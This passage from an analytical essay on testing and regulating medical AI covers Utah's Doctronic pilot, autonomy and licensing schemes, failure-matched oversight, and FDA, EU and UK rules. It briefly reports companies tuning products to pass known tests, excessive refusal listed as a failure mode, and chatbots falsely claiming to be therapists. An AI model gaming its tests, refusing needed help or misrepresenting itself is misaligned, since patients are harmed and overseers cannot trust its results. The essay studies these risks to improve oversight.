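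Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum rate. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Results from Doctronic suggest that these marks may be too high. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the software's recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The second physician therefore upheld only about a third of the first one's objections. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the board,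 officials reported that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. Human experts might therefore miss these marks too, as with MYCIN's 90% target.

An agreement rate also counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that none of the disagreements had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". A pass mark based on serious errors would fit the purpose better, but it would need more cases, because the serious error rate could still be 1.2% even if none occurred in 250 patients.

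The monthly audits in the third phase could also miss rare errors. Suppose the software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample has 500 renewals, and the chance that it includes even one serious error is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Agreement on renewals was 91%. The two figures measure different things, which is a reason to demand evidence from the subtask that the permission covers.

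Even renewing prescriptions may be too broad a subtask. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. For three drugs that prevent clots, it wanted the software to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other warning signs, and to refer the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. Patients taking these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days.

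### Grading by autonomy

Many published schemes grade medical AI by how much it may do without a person. Ye and colleagues' four levels range from general explanation to drafting orders for a clinician's signature, and each level requires different evidence. An explanation should be accurate, complete and readable. Software that extracts facts from records should also show where each fact came from. Software that gives recommendations should be tested for calibration, abstention and how often it suggests something contraindicated for the patient. For software that drafts orders, testers should check that every order matches what the clinician intended.

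Other schemes define the levels differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three. At the lowest, a clinician confirms every output of an assistant, and at the highest, the system runs a whole workflow and calls a person only for exceptions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a hospital could restrict a very capable model to suggestions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction and bases its levels on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept.

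The level of autonomy mostly affects one factor in the harm formula, the share of errors that somebody catches, and gives little information about the other two. "Does this patient need an MRI?" and "Can this woman with chest pain wait?" both call for a recommendation, so they belong at the same level of Ye and colleagues' scheme. But a wrong answer might waste a scan in the first case and kill the woman in the second. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on medical robots, warns that a single autonomy label can hide such differences.

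*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* comes closer to a failure profile. It proposes that hospitals split work into tasks and sort them into four tiers by risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's judgment. Physicians would never delegate tasks in tier 0.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* has a simpler traffic-light scheme. Chart summaries for a clinician are green, diagnostic suggestions are yellow and need human review, and unsupervised triage is red unless there is formal evidence for it. A hospital can apply such a scheme before it has tested anything, but the colours depend on how risky a use seems. Ordinary review is supposed to be enough for chart summaries, although a clinician who reads only the summary can't see what it omits. A measured failure profile could move a use into a stricter or looser category.

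### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Medical training already grants permission task by task. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities* describes a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. Trainees first watch, then work beside a supervisor. Next they work alone while a supervisor checks everything, and later only the key items. Finally, they work independently. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that the same logic should apply to AI, because supervisors may trust a student to take a history in one situation but need to supervise that student closely in another.

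Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, asked whether it was time to license AI. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains the proposal in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* A system would first pass tests of particular skills, then work under supervision in selected hospitals, much as new doctors do in a residency. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges and withdraw them, and the system would take updated tests every year. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk functions, while developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

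Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a related proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, for systems that work with little or no supervision. In an interview in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Bergman gives the example of a system for a rural clinic. It would have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the American licensing examination. After a supervised period, it might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps at the clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years.

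The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, also divides permissions, separating informational from autonomous roles and preventive care from critical conditions.

These proposals are closer to permission by task than the word "licence" suggests, because all of them limit what a system may do. They differ from it most in relying on examinations. A human doctor's examination results are evidence of many abilities that the examination doesn't test, since someone who can explain heart failure will usually notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. Models have uneven abilities, so a good mark in one area is weaker evidence of ability in another. An examination could still screen out weak systems cheaply. The clinic could then build the failure profile during the supervised period by recording errors separately for each subtask and noting which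 ones its reviewers caught.

When a medical board suspends a doctor, one practice has to find a replacement, but if it suspends a model, every clinic that relies on that model loses it on the same day. By then, the same fault may have affected patients in all of those clinics. A licence for AI should therefore require each clinic to have a plan for working without the model.

### Matching the oversight to the failure

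A reviewer who reads every output is good at catching some failures and almost useless against others.

| Failure | Why a reader may miss it | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing on the page looks wrong | An independent list of what should be there |
| Fabricated fact | It reads like a true one | A link from each statement to its source |
| Missed danger sign | The software raises no alarm | Fixed questions and stop rules |
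| Faulty order | The explanation beside it may be correct | Orders held as drafts, with a log of who approved them |
| Changed software | The outputs look much as before | A fixed set of old cases, rerun after each change |
| Changed patients or treatments | The old cases still come out right | Fresh cases from current patients |

To catch omissions, an independent checker would list the essential facts from the record or a recording of the visit before seeing the draft note, much as MYCIN's judges wrote down their own treatment before rating others. This takes too long to do for every note, so a hospital might do it for a sample and have a second model check the rest. In the NOHARM test, review by another company's model helped more than self-review did.

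To help reviewers catch fabrications in a note, the software could link each statement to the line in the record that supports it and mark any statement without a link. But reviewers may trust a statement because it has a link, even when the linked text doesn't support it. CORA's wrong answers were more convincing when a citation seemed to support them, and Ye and colleagues report that models often cite papers that are only loosely relevant. Each link should therefore open the exact passage, so that a reviewer can compare it with the statement in seconds. Testers should also plant a few links that don't support their statements, to see whether reviewers notice. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to check.

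Legion's software must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. This rule doesn't help when the software misses one of these. The questions Utah proposed for drugs that prevent clots are more reliable because any "yes" sends the patient to a physician, regardless of the model's assessment, although patients may still answer wrongly.

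**Faulty orders.** Ye and colleagues point out that software can plan the right action and then send the wrong instruction to the hospital's computers. Reading the software's explanation would not reveal this error, so the clinician has to see the order itself, with the dose and the patient's name, before it takes effect.

When a hospital reruns its old cases on an updated tool, as MYCIN's developers advised, it should compare the old and new results case by case. Suppose the old and new versions of a triage tool each miss 6 of 600 emergencies, but only two of the misses are the same. The miss rate has not changed, yet the new version misses four emergencies that the old one caught. Someone should review those four cases before the hospital accepts the update.

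A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the software's clinical escalations too cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning might well improve the software, but it would probably also increase wrong approvals, and the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the software in use. A permission should name the version, instructions and thresholds that testers examined. If any of these changes, the permission should lapse until someone reruns the tests.

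A fixed set of test cases can't reflect later changes in patients or medicine. A case library from the year MYCIN's development ended would have kept the same answers after new antibiotics made some of them outdated. Testers need to add recent cases regularly and remove old ones whose answers no longer hold.

### Can permission by task work in practice?

Many products are open chats, and users bring up things the product has no permission to handle. A patient renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets may mention that her chest hurts. A developer can limit what a product does, as Utah requires of Doctronic, more easily than it can limit what people tell the product. Testers should therefore ask each product about things outside its task and record how it responds. A refusal can be as bad as a wrong answer if it delays help for someone having a heart attack. Any product that patients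 talk to should have to recognise an emergency and tell them to get help, whatever else it has permission to do.

Permission by task can govern what a hospital buys or what a prescription service may do, but it does little to control a general chatbot on someone's phone. Doctronic, for example, also offers a general health chatbot, and patients can ask it any question the renewal software declines.

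Approving one use of AI may also lead to others. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, who warns that approving one use in healthcare soon leads to far more than anyone first intended. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's experiment had grown to pilots from four companies by October 2026. Expansion is reasonable if each new use has its own evidence, but not if success with blood pressure tablets is used to justify letting AI start patients on new drugs.

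Failure profiles also go out of date quickly, because developers may replace a model within months. A hospital can rerun its stored cases on the new version in a day or so if software does most of the marking. Measuring how many errors its staff catch takes much longer. The old catch rate may be acceptable for a short time if the new version makes the same kinds of error in the same format. If the new version's errors are rarer or harder to spot, the hospital should assume a lower catch rate until it has tested staff with newly planted errors. It can also keep the old version until the tests are done, if the developer still offers it.

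Strict limits could do harm where there is no doctor. Ye and colleagues would rather have software that is 99% accurate on the 20% of cases it answers than software that is 80% accurate on 80% of them. In 1,000 cases, the first makes 2 errors and passes on 800 cases, while the second makes 160 errors and passes on 200. If a person gets a share q of the passed-on cases wrong, the totals are equal when

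2 + 800q = 160 + 200q

which gives q ≈ 26%. With a good doctor available, the cautious software leads to fewer errors. With nobody to take the other cases, or someone who would get more than about a quarter of them wrong, the bolder software may be better.

This is why the rule compares each use with the care that people in that place would otherwise get. A rural clinic without a doctor might properly permit a use that a city hospital forbids. But giving people a capable model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used language models judged urgency no better than those who used their ordinary resources. Permission based on a lack of doctors should also expire, because otherwise a clinic could keep arguing that the model is better than nothing and never hire a doctor.

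Two tools that each pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose a note-writing tool leaves out a penicillin allergy in 10 of 1,000 notes, and a prescribing tool working from complete notes gives penicillin to an allergic patient in 1 of 1,000 cases. If the prescribing tool reads the first tool's notes instead, and all ten patients have infections that call for penicillin, that number could rise to 11. A reviewer who compared those ten prescriptions with the notes would find nothing wrong. The hospital should test the two tools together, and its records should show which lines software wrote so that readers know which facts nobody has confirmed.

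Finally, companies that know the test may tune their products to pass it. The best protection is to keep the cases secret and give an outsider control of the test, as the IDx-DR trial did. But running a case on a company's servers reveals the case to the company, even if not the answer. Hospitals would need contracts that forbid the company to keep test cases or train on them, and a steady supply of new cases. They can also compare the test results with the product's later performance. If physicians auditing real renewals find three times as many serious errors as expected from the test, the hospital should tighten supervision at once, whether the cause is tuning, an unrepresentative test or a change in its patients.

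## What do regulators permit now, and on what evidence?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom permit medical software for a stated purpose, but they seldom ask how often it fails at each subtask. How strictly they treat a product depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells software to adjust insulin doses must first satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a general chatbot can answer a question about insulin without any regulator having checked it for that task.

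### Intended use in American law

The FDA can regulate only software functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That definition depends on intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which a maker offers a product. In an example from the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a tool that transcribes clinical notes probably falls outside the FDA's oversight. If the same software also suggests diagnoses, the FDA could regulate that function as a device. American law therefore already separates some subtasks within one product.

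In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about care, or makes recommendations to the professional.
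- It shows enough of the basis for each recommendation that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

The third condition excludes software that advises patients, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's ordinary device policies still cover such software.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on January 6, 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version had argued that it added restrictions with no basis in the statute. That version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or a risk score for a particular disease. Under the new version, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the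 software meets the other conditions. It takes a similar approach to some risk scores. These products are still legally devices, so the FDA could decide to enforce the rules without a new law.

| What the software does | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | Probably not a device |
| Gives a doctor a list of options and the reasons for them, with no urgent decision | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
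| Estimates the risk of future heart trouble from standard measurements, for a clinician | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Needs authorisation |
| Tells a patient how much insulin to take | Needs authorisation |

Time matters because a clinician in a hurry can't review the software's reasoning. Software that listed possible diagnoses for the woman with chest pain would probably need authorisation, since her doctor has minutes to act. The same software might be exempt if it listed them for a patient who had been tired for three months.

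The exemption depends on an assumption about how many errors reviewers catch, which nobody has to test. A maker must give clinicians the basis for a recommendation but does not have to show that they notice wrong recommendations. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could see its sources and still caught only about a third of its wrong answers. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome the clearer rules but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

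### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models. Yet the company UpDoc says it has FDA clearance for a product in which patients talk to language models.

On December 23, 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, a product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first enters the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software applies the clinician's rules and tells the patient the next dose. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the software locks and advises the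 patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA's public documents on UpDoc mention a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that press coverage in 2024 named GPT-4 and Google models as parts of UpDoc's technology. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, could not tell whether UpDoc's announcement in June 2026 referred to the December clearance or a later one. The most likely explanation is that a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose, and that the FDA does not count this as a generative AI device. Nothing in the public record shows the FDA authorising a language model to diagnose, judge urgency or choose a treatment.

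UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. UpDoc's maker compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. The company submitted tests of UpDoc's software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. It did no clinical testing for the application, whereas the maker of IDx-DR had run a 900-patient trial.

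That is easier to defend for the dose calculation than for the conversation. Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 118 and the software records 180. A typical target range is 80 to 130, so the rules might raise her insulin when they should leave it unchanged. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20%, so a dose of 20 units could rise to 24 at most. This limit makes a single mistake less dangerous but not less frequent. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't give the rate of such mistakes, which a failure profile would report separately.

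Two other products show how close the FDA has come to authorising generated text. In September 2026 it cleared software from DeepHealth that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays but leaves the radiologist to write the report. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the software as built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular jobs. In late November Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026) that its report-drafting software had received a breakthrough designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the FDA during review but not permission to sell.

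### Changes agreed in advance

Normally a maker must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe certain future changes, and the tests each must pass, in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

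UpDoc's plan allows it to add newly approved insulins, support more languages and accept readings from other equipment. Each update must pass all its automated tests, including old ones that the company reruns to check that nothing else has broken. Readings imported from a new source must match manually entered ones exactly. No update may replace the fixed dosing rules with something less predictable.

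None of the categories explicitly covers replacing a language model. UpDoc would have to work out whether such a change fitted the plan or needed a new application. This is harder for a company that rents its model from another developer, because the developer may update it on its own schedule. The FDA has asked for ideas on this problem, including contracts that require the developer to give notice of updates.

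### What the FDA may ask for next

The FDA has held two advisory meetings on generative AI. At the first, in November 2024, FDA scientist Badano compared three ways of testing it, according to the FDA. Standard test sets allow large comparisons but may reward a model for fitting those particular data. Expert review is closer to clinical practice but is slow and subjective. Automated marking needs careful supervision. The second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with mental health devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair set aside broadly available AI tools at the start.

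In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. It ranks each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in the paper's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that advice to patients may rank higher than the same advice to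 clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error.

These two scales cover severity and, roughly, the chance that someone catches an error. The FDA suggests ten elements for testing how often a product fails, and a maker would use those that suit its product.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Late warnings and false reassurance, but also needless ones |
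| Staying within scope | Drift into other tasks, and excessive refusal |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Missing questions, incomplete differentials, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses for weight and kidney function, units, impossible values |
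| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, and automation bias |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Subgroups | Worse results for some dialects, ages or levels of literacy |
| Acting with other software | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

This proposal is the closest any regulator has come to a failure profile. Testers would score the product that people will use, not the language model alone. The maker would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods: tests on past cases, silent deployment, tests with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. For questions without a single right answer, testers could compare the product with a panel's consensus or a median clinician, which would avoid setting a pass mark that no human has met.

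The list has no separate element for choosing tests or writing notes, and the elements would matter only if the FDA set standards for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not say how much evidence each level of risk requires. The discussion paper also does not say which products count as devices. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed several years later.

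The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. But monitoring finds them after patients have been exposed. Suppose software detects all of 300 emergencies in testing. It could still miss up to 1% of emergencies in use, so if clinics used it for 10,000 emergencies, as many as 100 people might receive false reassurance. Some would go to a different hospital when they got worse, and the maker might never hear of them. Accepting more uncertainty makes more sense for software whose errors are mild and quickly visible.

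### Use before authorisation

The FDA already lets a few companies put unauthorised products into use. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules while patients use the maker's device in a related Medicare programme. The FDA expects to choose about ten makers in each of four areas, which cover conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk. Makers propose performance goals, regularly report problems and eventually apply for authorisation.

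One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026) describes software that checks each patient message before it reaches the language model and each reply before the patient hears it. A clinician receives safety alerts. MedTech Dive reports that the second participant was Cadence, whose software helps manage high blood pressure.

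The pilot mainly measures whether patients get better. That is the most important result, but it won't show why a product failed. If patients with depression do not improve, the maker needs to know whether the software asked poor questions, gave poor advice or missed signs of danger.

### Utah's permission and Illinois's ban

Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a clearer case of permission by task, since it lets software renew certain prescriptions but not start new ones. Physicians review every renewal for the first 1,250 patients and only a monthly sample after that.

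The state did this by relaxing some of its own rules for one company, which accepted limits and reporting requirements in return. It can't relax federal device law. On the FDA's proposed scale, Doctronic's software would start as a tool that acts under supervision and end as one that acts alone. Its place on the other scale would depend on the drug, since wrongly renewing a heart-rhythm drug is usually more dangerous than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet.

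Utah's evidence comes from the task it permits, unlike the evidence from a licensing examination. But the agreement relaxes supervision after a set number of patients and sets no maximum rate of serious errors. Even if the first 1,250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.24%.

Other states have forbidden particular uses. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with safeguards, for keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or produce treatment plans that no professional has reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada restricted AI in mental health care earlier the same year, and California has barred AI products from implying that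 their advice comes from a licensed clinician.

Illinois forbids AI to conduct therapy. Its law divides the work by task, as a failure profile would, but without measuring failures. A ban is quick to apply and makes sense where errors are serious and hard to detect. However, the law has no provision for lifting the ban if better evidence emerges, even though the FDA's pilot is collecting evidence on software that does something very close to therapy.

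### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation (a notified body) has to examine the evidence for all three classes. Most other software is in class I, for which makers generally declare compliance themselves.

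A language model that advised a nurse whether the woman with chest pain could wait might therefore be in class III, while one that advised on mild acne might be in class IIa. The law has no equivalent of the American exception for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Makers must supply clinical evidence for the software's intended purpose. If they define that purpose narrowly, the evidence will probably cover one subtask. If they define it broadly, as "supporting diagnosis", good results on naming diseases could hide poor results on recognising emergencies.

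The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that use AI and need review by a notified body. Most diagnostic language models sold as devices would therefore qualify. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. Makers must state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias, but it does not require makers to measure how many errors those overseers catch.

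As passed, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. Under either schedule, the duties for medical devices had not begun by the end of 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening the rules for medical software and no longer applying the high-risk duties to medical devices directly.

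### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Under these rules much diagnostic software falls into class I, so its maker can register it without an independent check. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, plans to move more of this software into higher classes. Until then, a program that must be assessed by a notified body in Ireland can be sold in Great Britain on its maker's own declaration.

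NHS England published guidance on AI note-taking in April 2025. Under this guidance, software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is probably a medical device, while software that only transcribes speech probably is not. A summarising product needs at least class I status. Its supplier and the hospital must each assess the clinical risks, and clinicians must check the output before it goes into the record.

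This is a sensible boundary, since a summary can leave out a fact that a transcript would contain. But class I status gives little assurance about how often that happens. Checking the output is also a poor way to catch omissions, which were the main weakness of the models that wrote ward-round records.

### Chatbots that anyone can ask

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 10,000 of them had an emergency and was told to wait, that would be 23,000 people a week. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

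This statement matters legally because American, European and British device law all depend on the maker's purpose. In the United States, a disclaimer is not decisive, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. So far, though, general chatbots have stayed outside the agency's oversight. MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman as saying that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

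A company can avoid the need for FDA authorisation by claiming less for its product. Another FDA revision in January 2026 widened the category of general wellness products, which need no authorisation. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that a wearable device in this category may estimate blood pressure and suggest that the user see a professional, but may not label the reading abnormal. They expect this to confuse people. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which sells some glucose sensors without a prescription. Since 2024 the company has used generative AI to turn data from these sensors into wellness advice for each user, and it said it did not have to submit this feature to the FDA before release.

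The makers have a reasonable case. People have long looked up symptoms in books and search engines, and nobody licenses those for each disease. A chatbot that refused every medical question would be useless to someone who can't reach a doctor. It would also be hard to write an intended-use statement for a product that answers questions about everything. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, wants the FDA to take the lead. Otherwise, he says, companies face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and a backlash.

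Critics reply that people act on a chatbot's answers regardless of its terms of use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, even those not marketed for health. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, the researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. According to the FDA, speakers at the 2024 meeting had already called for stronger regulation of consumer health products that use generative AI.

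Chatbots are least like books when they give personal advice. A book describes the symptoms of a heart attack to every reader in the same words, while a chatbot asks a user about her own symptoms and tells her whether she can wait to seek care. In one structured test, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. A regulator could require makers to measure how well their chatbots judge urgency and publish the result, without having to approve every answer about diet or sleep. Neither the FDA nor device law in the EU or Britain currently requires this for general chatbots.
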